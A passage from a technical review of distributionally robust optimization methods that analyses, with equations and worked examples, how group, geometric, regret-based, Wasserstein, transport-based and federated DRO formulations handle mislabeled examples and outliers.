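*Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) learns the groups during training. On MultiNLI with randomly flipped labels, its method had better robust accuracy than ERM and group DRO.

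A small clean dataset helps more reliably. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training example affects performance on a target set with group labels, and weights it accordingly. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers flipped up to 40 percent of the class labels in the training data being reweighted. The method gave nearly all the mislabeled minority examples weights close to zero. But the target set stayed clean, which allowed the method to tell useful high-loss examples from harmful ones. The paper therefore recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of that set.

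Group labels can be wrong too, and the errors distort small groups most. If 5 percent of each group were mislabeled in a dataset of 8 minority and 92 majority examples, the recorded minority would contain 12.2 examples on average, and 38 percent of those would really belong to the majority. If the true minority had an average loss of 1 and the true majority 0.1, the recorded minority's average loss would be only 0.66. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes a method for noisy group labels that assumes their overall proportions are right. Random swaps like these would violate that assumption.

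*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) replaces fixed group labels with probabilities, so an uncertain example counts partly towards several groups. On Waterbirds, with group labels for only 5 percent of the validation set, the method's worst-group accuracy was 13.2 points higher than JTT's and 2.1 points higher than that of SSA, another method that works with few group labels. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) takes a more cautious approach, optimising against the worst assignment of the unlabeled examples to groups and using the known group proportions to rule out implausible assignments. This approach beat ERM in the paper's experiments, but the adversary regains some of the freedom it loses under fixed groups, because it can gather high-loss examples into one group.

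Another option is to stop the adversary from putting all the weight on one group. Cao and colleagues allow for a penalty on departures from equal group weights. This penalty limits the damage from a noisy group, but it also limits the protection for a neglected one.

Despite these difficulties, dropping the groups is usually worse for someone who has particular groups in mind. *No Subclass Left Behind* notes that less structured ambiguity sets generally give poorer results in that case.

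### Letting weight flow only between neighbours

In their work on data geometry, Liu and colleagues restrict the adversary using similarity between examples instead of groups. They connect each training example to its $k$ nearest neighbours and let the adversary move weight only along these connections. Moving weight to a distant example takes many steps, so it counts as a larger change than moving it to a neighbour.

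With $w_i$ for the weight of example $i$ and $a_{ij}$ for the strength of a connection, the weights change according to

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=\sum_{j\sim i}a_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\ell_i-\ell_j)\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\sim i}a_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\log w_j-\log w_i),$$

where the sums run over the neighbours of $i$, and $\kappa_{ij}$ is the current weight of whichever example is sending. In the first term, weight flows from an example to any neighbour with a higher loss, at a rate proportional to the difference. The second term pushes weight back towards an even spread, with a strength of $\beta$. Training starts from equal weights, runs this flow for a fixed time, and updates the model on the reweighted loss. Liu and colleagues use the running time as the budget, since the distance itself has no convenient formula.

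Suppose an error has a loss of 5, and its five neighbours and all other examples have a loss of 0.1. If we ignore the second term, weight flows quickly from the neighbours to the error, but none flows into the neighbours to replace it, because their losses are no higher than those around them. The error can therefore never hold more than six times its ordinary weight, however high its loss and however long the flow runs. Under KL with a fixed temperature, it could take nearly all the weight in the dataset. Real losses vary, and the second term slowly refills the neighbours, so six is only a rough limit.

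The same equation prevents the method from helping a minority that has no connections to the majority in the graph. Flow along a connection only moves weight from one end to the other, so the minority's total weight stays the same.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where some features depended on the true label and others on a misleading attribute that matched the label in 85 percent of training examples. They evaluated linear models on test data in which the attribute was either unrelated to the label or always its opposite. The table gives the models' accuracy after training with correct labels and with 4 percent of the labels flipped.

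| Method | Unrelated, correct labels | Unrelated, 4% flipped | Opposite, correct labels | Opposite, 4% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.159 | 0.157 |
| KL-DRO | 0.654 | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.269 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 0.734 | 0.666 | 0.644 | 0.554 |
| Geometric DRO | 0.768 | 0.760 | 0.767 | 0.703 |

The geometric method was best in every column, but resistance to noise explains only a small part of its lead. Under the strongest shift, it led chi-squared DRO by 12 points with correct labels and by 15 with flipped labels. The geometric method lost 6 points from the flips, KL-DRO lost 7 and chi-squared DRO lost 9. The difference was clearer when the attribute was unrelated to the label, where the geometric method lost 1 point and chi-squared DRO lost 7.

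A regression simulation gives stronger evidence. The training set had 10,000 points, 5 percent of them in a minority where a misleading feature had the opposite relationship to the target. Liu and colleagues corrupted 20 points by adding one standard deviation to each target. This raised KL-DRO's typical error on the minority from 0.71 to 0.88, eliminating its advantage over ERM, which had an error of 0.85 on the same noisy data. The geometric method's minority error rose only from 0.49 to 0.54, but it did worse than ERM on the majority, with an error of 0.54 compared with 0.34.

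The number of neighbours, $k$, also affects the result. With correct targets, the error on the minority was 0.49 for $k=5$ and 0.51 for $k=20$, but 0.67 for $k=100$, when the graph had begun to merge the two groups. Liu and colleagues prove that if every example is connected to every other and the budget is unlimited, the method becomes a form of KL-DRO. The best $k$ probably varies between datasets, and choosing it without knowing which examples are in the minority would raise the same model-selection problem that DORO has.

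The method relies on errors being isolated and minorities being clustered. In both simulations the researchers chose the corrupted points at random, which favours isolation. Even then, the method weakens as noise increases. If a mislabeled example has five neighbours, the chance that at least one of them is also mislabeled rises from 18 percent at 4 percent noise to 67 percent at 20 percent noise. Human errors cluster more than random ones because annotators tend to confuse the same kinds of cases. Melanomas that annotators recorded as moles may well be one another's nearest neighbours, and a patient with a rare presentation may have no close neighbour. Distance between raw images may also be a poor measure of whether they show the same thing, so the result depends on the features used to build the graph.

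Liu and colleagues tested a 20 percent noise level on coloured MNIST digits, where colour predicts the recorded label during training but misleads during testing. Test accuracy was 70 percent for the geometric method, 42 percent for chi-squared DRO and 29 percent for KL-DRO. But KL-DRO had fitted every training label, including the flipped ones, while the geometric method had fitted 72 percent of them. Much of the difference may therefore come from memorisation, which early stopping can also limit. The label errors were also random. A direct test would need real data, to compare the graph positions of actual annotation errors with those of actual minority examples.

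In *Geometry-Calibrated DRO*, Liu and colleagues add geometry-based correction terms to the regression objective to reduce the influence of noisy samples. They report better results than conventional DRO methods, but only for regression. They relate their objective to the Helmholtz free energy in physics, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. The 2022 objective already had a similar form. Its adversary maximises the weighted loss plus $\beta$ times the entropy of the weights, which is like minimising free energy at temperature $\beta$, with high loss treated as low energy.

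### Subtracting the loss that no model can avoid

In Piratla and colleagues' simulation, group DRO chose the noisy group because of loss that no model could have removed. Suppose that at some point in training two groups have these losses:

| Group | Current loss | Lowest achievable loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority with 20% flipped labels | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Clean minority | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

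An adversary that looks at the raw loss picks the majority, where further training can gain almost nothing. One that looks at the excess picks the minority. Agarwal and Zhang's regret objective applies this to every distribution in the ambiguity set:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)]-\min_{\theta'}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta';x,y)]\Big\}.$$

Subtracting the baseline removes noise only if the adversary can't select examples by their labels. Suppose 90 percent of the examples with a certain input have label A and 10 percent have label B. An f-divergence adversary can put all its weight on the B examples. The label is then perfectly predictable, so the lowest achievable loss is zero and the regret equals the raw loss. The adversary must therefore be restricted, for example to choosing among groups. Agarwal and Zhang also describe adversaries whose weights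 depend only on the input, which keeps the mix of A and B labels fixed.

The lowest achievable loss is unknown, and it is hard to estimate for large networks. Agarwal and Zhang estimate it by fitting a second model to the same training data with the adversary's weights. A network that can memorise wrong labels will have a loss near zero on any group, so again there is almost nothing to subtract. Measuring the baseline on separate data avoids this, but a small group may not have enough examples to spare. The baseline would then be too high, making the group look harder than it is, and the adversary would give it too little weight.

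Their guarantees apply to simpler models. If no example can receive more than $B$ times its original weight, the worst regret of the fitted model exceeds the best possible worst regret by at most order $B/\sqrt n$. For squared error and a convex set of models, this improves to order $B/n$. They also prove that DRO can't in general approach its best worst-case loss faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The drawback is that computation grows in proportion to the number of distributions and to the square of the number of examples.

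Excess loss is useful for language models because some text is inherently harder to predict. In 2019, Oren and colleagues subtracted a simple baseline model's loss from the language model's loss, so that a topic would not gain weight merely for being hard to predict. DoReMi, a 2023 method for choosing the proportions of different sources in the training text, trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model using group DRO on its excess loss over the first. It uses the resulting proportions to train a larger model. A source full of random characters has a high loss under both small models, so it gains little weight unless the second model does worse on it.

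*Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) combines several labeled datasets to make predictions for an unlabeled one. It maximises a worst-case reward instead of minimising regret, which is meant to make sources with unequal noise comparable and use prior information efficiently.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies regret to chatbot training, where a language model learns to write replies that a reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates human preferences. The method adjusts the score of each sampled reply and measures the adversary's changes with the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute changes), for which the solution has a simple form. For $G$ replies to a prompt, the adjustment takes $G$ exponentials and one normalization, which is negligible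 next to the computation needed to generate the replies. Regret objectives can therefore require little extra computation if the ambiguity set has a convenient shape.

### Building the set from plausible distributions

One can also make the whole ambiguity set smaller. Tsang and Shehadeh mix the training distribution with the worst case:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{(1-\theta_0)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell(\theta;x,y)]+\theta_0\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)]\Big\},$$

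where $\theta_0$ ranges from 0 for ERM to 1 for DRO. They prove that some value of $\theta_0$ gives an unbiased estimate of the true optimal cost, under mild assumptions. For outliers, the mixture is a dimmer switch. In the 100-example case, with CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ and $\theta_0=0.5$, the errors' share falls from 20 to 11 percent and the minority's from 80 to 44, so the ratio between them stays at four to one.

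*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) discusses using Huber's contamination model as an ambiguity set. The set contains every mixture of the training distribution with a fraction $\epsilon$ of any other distribution. The worst-case loss is then $(1-\epsilon)$ times the average training loss plus $\epsilon$ times the highest possible loss. For squared error with unbounded targets, this is infinite for every model, so the set must also limit where the other distribution can put its weight.

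*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) builds the adversary's set of distributions from a list of plausible environments, such as hospitals, and a list of plausible labelers, such as individual annotators. Each pair of environment and labeler defines one distribution, and the set contains these distributions and all their mixtures. For example, three hospitals and four annotators give 12 pairs. The expected loss of a mixture is an average of the losses on its parts, so the worst case is always one of the 12. Because the listed pairs define the set, there is no radius to tune.

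With a single environment, the largest total variation distance between two distributions in the set (the biggest difference in the probability of any event) equals the highest rate of disagreement between two annotators, which can be measured directly. With several environments, annotator disagreement interacts with differences between the environments. For example, if two annotators disagree only about a narrow range of borderline cases, their disagreement rate will be low at a hospital that sees few such cases, but a modest change in the patients can raise it.

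This adversary can select an annotator but not that annotator's individual mistakes. If one of the four is careless, that person's labels will often have the highest loss, and the model will train on them just as group DRO trained on the noisy group. Every labeler in Venkatesh and colleagues' set is considered plausible, so someone has to decide beforehand whose labels to include.

In *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues restrict an adversary that moves examples instead of reweighting them. They use knowledge from related datasets to control the directions in which examples can move, which makes the Wasserstein set smaller. They propose this mainly for small samples, where the standard set can be too conservative.

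## What do outliers do when the adversary moves examples?

A Wasserstein adversary can move any training example, with a penalty that grows with the distance. The same penalty determines how far a contaminated dataset lies from the clean one. Suppose 1 percent of the examples are outliers, each 100 units from where a clean example would be. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one dataset into the other, so these outliers can change it by up to $0.01\cdot100=1$. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the smallest average squared distance, so the same outliers can change it by up to $\sqrt{0.01\cdot100^2}=10$.

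The ambiguity set is supposed to contain the clean distribution, which may now require a Wasserstein-2 ball of radius 10. That ball also contains every distribution you get by moving all the examples 10 units in any direction. If the clean inputs have a standard deviation of 1, hardly any of these distributions could occur in practice. Wang, Shen and colleagues gave this as the reason plain Wasserstein DRO is unsuitable for contaminated data in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2024).

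Wrong labels can be even worse when examples with different labels are treated as infinitely far apart. If the errors change the proportion of examples with each label, the clean distribution is infinitely far from the observed one, so no finite radius is large enough to include it.

### Inherited or amplified sensitivity

A ball that is too wide makes the model too cautious, but that doesn't mean the adversary gives outliers more weight. For linear models we can check this directly. Suppose the loss changes by at most $\zeta$ per unit of the model's output $\theta^\top x$. Moving an input by a distance $D$ changes the output by at most $D\|\theta\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm dual to the one that measures distance (for Euclidean distance, the two are the same). The loss then rises by at most $\zeta\|\theta\|_* D$. Since the average distance can't exceed $\rho$, the average loss rises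 by at most $\rho\zeta\|\theta\|_*$. For the logistic, hinge and absolute losses, the adversary can get as close to this limit as it likes by moving a few examples very far. Li and colleagues build on the resulting identity:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_1(\hat P_n,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\rho\,\zeta\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

The penalty doesn't depend on the data, and every example keeps its ordinary weight of $1/n$. In the 100-example case, the two mislabeled examples still have 2 percent of the weight. Wasserstein-1 DRO is therefore as sensitive to outliers as ERM. That sensitivity can be severe, because the gradient of an example's loss is proportional to its input. An input 100 times as long as the others can have a gradient 100 times as large.

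The harm comes from widening the ball. Take a logistic classifier for two equally common classes, with centres one unit on either side of the origin. The penalty sets all of its coefficients to zero once $\rho$ reaches half the length of the average of $y_i x_i$. On the clean data that length is 1, so the threshold is 0.5. Moving 1 percent of the inputs by 100 units changes the average by at most 1, so its length is at most 2 and the threshold is at most 1. But we may need a radius of 1 for the ball to contain the clean distribution, and at that radius the classifier gives every input a probability of one half.

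The Wasserstein-2 adversary is somewhat different because it can amplify errors, though only through the penalty it adds. For linear regression with squared error, the square root of the worst-case loss is the root mean squared error plus $\rho\|\theta\|_*$, so no example gains weight relative to another. For other smooth losses and a small radius, the penalty is approximately $\rho$ times the root mean square of the loss's slope with respect to the input. With the logistic loss this slope is $(1-p)\|\theta\|$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the recorded label, so poorly fitted examples add more to the penalty. In the 100-example case, the mislabeled examples supply 33 percent of the sum of squared slopes and the minority 53 percent.

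We don't need a wide ball if we know how the noise arose, for example because someone added it at random to protect privacy. Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, put a Wasserstein ball around the noisy data and keep every clean distribution that the known noise would turn into one inside the ball. They prove that, under mild conditions such as noise with mean zero, this is less conservative than treating the noisy data as clean. Their result is about the worst-case value, not performance on new data, and it doesn't help with outliers of unknown origin.

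### A distance that ignores part of the data

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, change the distance so that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data costs nothing to replace:

$$W_p^\epsilon(P,Q)=\inf_{P':\,\mathrm{TV}(P',P)\le\epsilon}W_p(P',Q),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the distance between the contaminated and clean data in the opening example falls from 1 or 10 to 0. The radius then has to cover only small perturbations and sampling error.

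The adversary can use the same allowance. It may take 1 percent of the data and put it a million units away for free. Nietert and colleagues prevent this by restricting it to a family $\mathcal{G}$ of plausible clean distributions:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{G}:\;W_p^\epsilon(P_{\text{train}},Q)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)].$$

In the main case, $\mathcal{G}$ contains the distributions whose variance is at most 1 in every direction. A group with 1 percent of the mass can lie at most about 10 units from the mean, because at that distance it contributes $0.01\cdot10^2=1$ to the variance.

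Their guarantee concerns the clean distribution $P$. They assume that someone has first perturbed it by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\rho$ and then replaced a fraction $\epsilon$ of the result. If the loss of the best model changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the data, the fitted model's expected loss on $P$ exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

$$L\,(\rho+\sqrt{d\,\epsilon}),$$

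where $d$ is the number of dimensions. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate for all families of such losses. With 100 dimensions and 1 percent outliers, $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$ is 1. But if the best model's loss depends only on $k$ linear combinations of the data, $k$ replaces $d$. The absolute error of a linear regression depends on just one, $\theta^\top x-y$, so the term falls to 0.1.

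The problem as stated is hard to solve, because the family $\mathcal{G}$ isn't convex. Nietert and colleagues therefore estimate the centre of the clean data with a trimmed mean $z_0$, and require only that the average squared distance from $z_0$ be at most $\sigma^2$. They also let the distance delete training data without replacing it. The worst case then becomes a minimum over two prices:

$$\inf_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge0}\;\lambda_1\sigma^2+\lambda_2\rho^p+\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\epsilon}\Big[\sup_{\xi}\;\ell(\theta;\xi)-\lambda_1\|\xi-z_0\|^2-\lambda_2\|\xi-z\|^p\Big],$$

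where $z$ is a training example, consisting of an input and its label, and $\xi$ is the place to which the adversary moves it.

CVaR at level $1-\epsilon$ drops the lowest values, and the $\lambda_1$ term can put a high-loss outlier among them. Suppose the loss equals the distance from $z_0$, with 99 examples at distance 1 and one outlier at distance 100. Let $\sigma=1$, $p=1$, $\lambda_2=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. With $\lambda_1=0$, CVaR drops a good example and keeps the outlier, for a total of $2+\rho$. With $\lambda_1=0.1$, each good example has a value of 0.9, and the outlier has a value of $-90$ even after the adversary moves it to the point that maximizes this value. CVaR now drops the outlier, and the total falls to $1+\rho$. The formula minimizes over $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so $\lambda_1=0.1$ is a better choice than $\lambda_1=0$.

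The method drops an example if it is too far from the centre relative to its loss. It can't detect a mislabeled example with an ordinary input unless the label itself makes the example distant. A correct example from a remote minority may also look just like an outlier.

For losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions, such as the absolute and hinge losses, a standard convex solver can find the solution. The convex program grows with the number of training examples. The user must know the perturbation size $\rho$ and either $\epsilon$ or $\sigma$, each up to a constant factor.

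Nietert and colleagues tested this on small linear regressions with absolute error. In 10 percent of the examples, they multiplied the inputs by 8 and the target by $-64$, giving those examples a slope of $-8$ times the true one. With 10 to 100 examples, their method had a low excess loss when it assumed 10 or 20 percent contamination. They designed the corruption so that the excess loss of standard Wasserstein DRO grows without limit as the multiplier increases. But ERM fails in the same way. With normally distributed inputs and plenty of data, absolute-error regression switches to the corrupted slope once the multiplier exceeds 9, because at 9 the outliers' total weight of $0.1\cdot9$ equals the clean examples' 0.9. The experiment therefore supports their method but doesn't show that the moving adversary caused the problem.

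### A price for discarding data

Wang and colleagues replace the fixed allowance with a price. Their distance comes from unbalanced optimal transport, in which the plan need not carry all of the original mass. The adversary first reweights the training data into some distribution $\bar P$, paying $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence, and then moves $\bar P$ to $Q$ at the usual cost:

$$UW(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)=\inf_{\bar P}\Big\{W_c(Q,\bar P)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar P\,\|\,\hat P_n)\Big\}.$$

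Discarding 1 percent of the data incurs a penalty of $-\beta\log0.99$, or about $0.01\beta$, whether those examples lie 100 units away or a million. A small ball can therefore contain the clean distribution.

The set also contains distributions with even more outliers than the training data, since the adversary can raise the weight on outliers as well as lower it. To rule these out, the user supplies a function $h$, such as the distance from an estimated centre, that is high for suspected outliers, and the method subtracts $h$ from the loss. Wang and colleagues report that without such prior knowledge the method can do worse than traditional DRO.

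They prove an exact dual for the ball, but it requires the loss minus $h$ to be concave in the data, which few common losses satisfy unless $h$ is strongly curved. A version that charges a price $\lambda$ per unit of $UW$ instead of fixing a radius needs almost no conditions:

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\beta\log\bigg(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\Big(\frac{\sup_\xi\{\ell(\theta;\xi)-h(\xi)-\lambda c(\xi,z_i)\}}{\lambda\beta}\Big)\bigg).$$

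This is the objective of KL-penalised DRO at temperature $\lambda\beta$, applied to losses that the adversary has raised by moving examples and the user has lowered by $h$. The method therefore includes a reweighting adversary that favours high losses, and only $h$ counteracts it. In the 100-example case at temperature 1, ignoring movement, mislabeled examples get 71 percent of the weight, as under KL, if they have ordinary inputs and the same $h$ as everything else. Their share falls to 0.6 percent if $h$ is 6 for them and 0 for all other examples. If $h$ is also 6 for the minority, because it too lies far from the centre, the minority gets 0.05 percent.

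Wang and colleagues explain the method's robustness by considering a large $\lambda$, which penalizes movement so heavily that the adversary leaves the examples in place and only weights each one by $e^{-h/(\lambda\beta)}$. But if $\beta$ stays fixed, a larger $\lambda$ also raises the temperature $\lambda\beta$, which makes the weights more equal. In the limit, $h$ has no effect because it doesn't depend on $\theta$, and the method reduces to ERM. The method stays robust only if $\beta$ falls as $\lambda$ rises.

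The practical advantages over partial transport are that a stochastic gradient method can process one example at a time and the user doesn't have to fix $\epsilon$ in advance. In regression and classification experiments, Wang and colleagues found better robustness to outliers with less computation. They give no bound on how far the fitted model is from the best one on clean data.

### Estimating the clean gradient

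In both of these methods, one ambiguity set handles the outliers in the training data and the uncertainty around them. Li and colleagues treat contamination and later shift separately. They want the best model for the worst shift away from the *clean* distribution,

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,W_1(P,Q)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)],$$

and have only a sample in which an adversary has replaced a fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples. By the identity for linear models, the shift contributes only the norm penalty, which involves no data. It remains to minimise the average loss on clean data that nobody has seen.

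The solution uses the fact that a convex loss with slope at most $\zeta$ is the upper envelope of its tangents:

$$\ell_y(t)=\max_{|a|\le\zeta}\{a\,t-\ell_y^*(a)\},$$

where $t=\theta^\top x$ and $\ell_y^*$ is the convex conjugate, which records where the tangent with slope $a$ crosses the axis. With one slope $a_i$ per example, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{a_1,\dots,a_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[a_i\,\theta^\top x_i-\ell_{y_i}^*(a_i)\big]+\rho\,\zeta\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

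The parameters now meet the data only in the vector $\frac1n\sum_i a_i x_i$. This is an average, and robust statistics has good methods for estimating averages from contaminated samples. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Apply a robust mean estimator to the vectors $a_i x_i$.
2. Update $\theta$ using this estimate and the norm penalty.
3. Update each slope $a_i$ using the example as recorded, whether or not it is corrupted.

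The third step is safe because a corrupted example affects only its own slope in that step. The estimator in the first step can already tolerate a small fraction of arbitrary vectors.

The estimator finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, reduces the weight of those farthest out in that direction, and repeats until it has removed about $2\epsilon$ of the weight. This works in the 10,000-dimensional case where trimming by loss kept the outliers. Those outliers are about as far out as the other vectors, but because they all sit at one spot, the variance in that direction is about $0.1\cdot0.9\cdot100^2=900$, compared with about 1 in every other direction.

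Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the worst-case loss of the fitted model exceeds the best achievable by at most order

$$\sigma\,\zeta\,\|\theta^*\|\,\sqrt\epsilon,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best model and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the clean inputs in every direction. The sample must have roughly $d/\epsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 dimensions and 1 percent contamination, that is on the order of 100,000. More data doesn't reduce the error below this level, and four times the contamination doubles it. The number of rounds is of order $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, each with one call to an estimator whose best versions run in nearly linear time. The user needs to know $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$, and a rough upper limit on the size of $\theta^*$.

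The result covers linear models with the logistic, hinge, absolute or Huber loss. It excludes squared error, because under a Wasserstein-1 adversary any loss that grows faster than linearly has an infinite worst case. It also excludes neural networks, because neither the identity nor the convexity holds for them. The main text has proofs but no experiments, so the size of the constants in practice is still unknown.

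For mislabeled examples with ordinary inputs, the guarantee adds little to what the norm penalty achieves alone. Flipping a label changes the logistic loss by exactly $|\theta^\top x|$. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels are flipped, the average loss of any model changes by at most $\sigma\|\theta\|\sqrt\epsilon$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Minimising the penalised loss on the raw data therefore also gives an error of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, scaled by the norm of the fitted model plus that of $\theta^*$. The robust estimator helps most when the *inputs* are extreme, because a few extreme inputs can move the ordinary average by any amount.

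### Two sanity checks

Li and colleagues propose two checks for any method that claims to handle both outliers and distribution shift. The method should reduce to plain DRO when there are no outliers, and to ordinary robust learning from contaminated data when there is no shift. Their formulation passes both checks. They argue that many earlier formulations fail at least one, and they raise three objections to the partial-transport method of Nietert and colleagues.

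They first object that its error grows with the dimension. Their second example is the estimation of a mean with squared error, where the worst case is infinite for every estimate if $p<2$. Finally, they consider what happens as $\rho$ goes to zero. The worst case then becomes

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\epsilon}(\theta)+\epsilon\,\sup_{\xi}\ell(\theta;\xi),$$

which favours high losses even though no shift remains.

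The second and third objections concern a different training objective from the one Nietert and colleagues proposed. Li and colleagues restate it without the family $\mathcal{G}$ and describe the moment conditions as an aid to computation. In the 2023 paper, $\mathcal{G}$ is part of the definition, and Nietert and colleagues call such assumptions necessary for meaningful guarantees. With $\mathcal{G}$ in place, the adversary can't send mass to infinity, so the worst case for the mean is finite. At $\rho=0$, the risk bound still limits the error to order $L\sqrt{k\epsilon}$, however extreme the outliers are. Li and colleagues also derive a CVaR limit for the computable version, but only by letting $\sigma$ go to infinity, which removes the information that distinguishes an outlier from a clean example. In the example with 99 good points, this forces $\lambda_1$ to zero, and CVaR keeps the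 outlier. The objection therefore applies when we have no idea how spread out the clean data are, but Li and colleagues' own method also needs $\sigma$.

The objection about dimension is partly right. For the linear models that Li and colleagues study, the loss depends on one or two linear combinations of the data, so the contamination term doesn't grow with $d$. But the radius in the 2023 method must also cover the distance between the sample and the distribution it was drawn from, which in general shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$. In 10 dimensions, halving that distance takes about 1,000 times as much data. Nietert and colleagues show that a smaller radius can be enough under stronger conditions on the data.

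Unbalanced transport fails the check for robust learning more clearly. If the radius of its ball is zero, the adversary can't move or reweight any examples, and the objective is the average of $\ell-h$ over the contaminated data. Since $h$ doesn't depend on the model, minimizing this average is ERM with every outlier included.

| Method | No later shift | No outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Partial transport | Robust, if the family $\mathcal{G}$ is informative | Wasserstein DRO within $\mathcal{G}$; plain Wasserstein DRO if $\sigma\to\infty$ |
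| Unbalanced transport | ERM on the contaminated data at radius zero | Plain Wasserstein DRO if $h=0$ and $\beta\to\infty$ |
| Robust gradient estimates | Robust learning | Plain Wasserstein-1 DRO |

Separating contamination from shift is still an advance. Nietert and colleagues bound the loss on the clean distribution. Li and colleagues bound the worst loss after a shift away from it, which is the bound someone needs if they expect conditions to change after training, but their result covers a much narrower class of models.

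### Many datasets, and distances based on the loss

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience*, extend unbalanced transport to federated learning, in which clients such as hospitals train a shared model without exchanging their data. A second adversary chooses how much each client counts. With a weight $v_j$ for client $j$ and a fixed price for movement, the problem is equivalent to

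$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\sum_j v_j\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\hat P_j}\bigg[\exp\Big(\frac{\sup_\xi\{\ell(\theta;\xi)-h(\xi)-\lambda c(\xi,z)\}}{\lambda\beta}\Big)\bigg].$$

The sum has one term per client, so each client can work on its own term. In every round, a client draws an example, finds the worst place to move it, takes a gradient step, and sends the new parameters and the value of the exponential to a server. The server averages the parameters and raises the weight of clients with high values. Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, and that a solution for a given penalty for moving examples is also protected against every distribution in a ball whose radius can be calculated afterwards. They report substantial improvements over existing federated methods on synthetic and real data.

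Outliers can now gain influence both within a client, where the exponential gives more weight to examples with high losses, and across clients, where the second adversary gives more weight to clients with high averages. A hospital with many wrong labels that $h$ doesn't detect will therefore gain weight, as the noisy group did under group DRO. The problem is worse than with plain average losses because the exponential lets a few errors dominate a client's value.

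The choice of $h$ also affects who counts as an outlier. Wang and colleagues give the example of a medical model intended for young people, where $h$ could assign high values to older patients. They note that data that are normal for one client may be outliers for another, and that removing outliers could lose valuable rare cases. Yet in their algorithm the server sends the same $h$ to every client.

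Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, avoid measuring distances between examples altogether. They compare distributions by the losses that the available models would have on them. If $\hat R(\theta')$ is the estimated average loss of model $\theta'$, the adversary may choose any distribution $Q$ for which

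$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta';x,y)]\le\hat R(\theta')+\rho\quad\text{for every model }\theta',$$

subject to a limit on the second moment. An outlier that is far away but hardly affects any model's loss no longer makes the set wider.

Since the condition also holds for the model being trained, its worst-case loss is at most $\hat R(\theta)+\rho$. The adversary can't exceed this bound by concentrating on a few bad examples, so outliers matter only through the estimate $\hat R$. If $\hat R$ is the ordinary average, the method inherits ERM's sensitivity to outliers, much as Wasserstein-1 DRO does for linear models. Fang and colleagues therefore replace the average with a median of means. They divide the data into blocks, average the loss within each block, and take the median of these averages. The median is reliable as long as outliers affect fewer than half of the blocks.

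For piecewise linear losses, the method checks the condition on a random sample of models instead of all of them, which gives a convex program that standard solvers can handle. Checking fewer models gives the adversary more freedom, so the approximation is conservative. The reported results on new data are strong for regression with outliers.

Their theory for outliers is weaker than they suggest. They state that the median of means keeps an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ even with a constant fraction of outliers. If the standard deviation of the clean loss is at most $\sigma$, their bound on the error is

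$$4\sqrt e\,\sigma\,\Gamma(\epsilon)\sqrt{\frac{1+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \Gamma(\epsilon)=\frac{\sqrt{2(1+2\epsilon)}}{(1-2\epsilon)^{3/2}},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. But it applies only if $\delta$ is at most $e^{-(1-2\epsilon)^2n/8}$. With 5 percent outliers, $\log(1/\delta)$ must then be at least $0.10\,n$, which cancels the $n$ in the denominator. The bound is never below about $3.6\,\sigma$, however large the dataset. The number of outliers grows with the data, so the number of blocks has to grow too, and the blocks never become large enough for their averages to be precise. An error of order $1/\sqrt n$ is possible if the number of outliers stays fixed as the dataset grows.

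## How does adversarial training treat mislabeled and hard examples?

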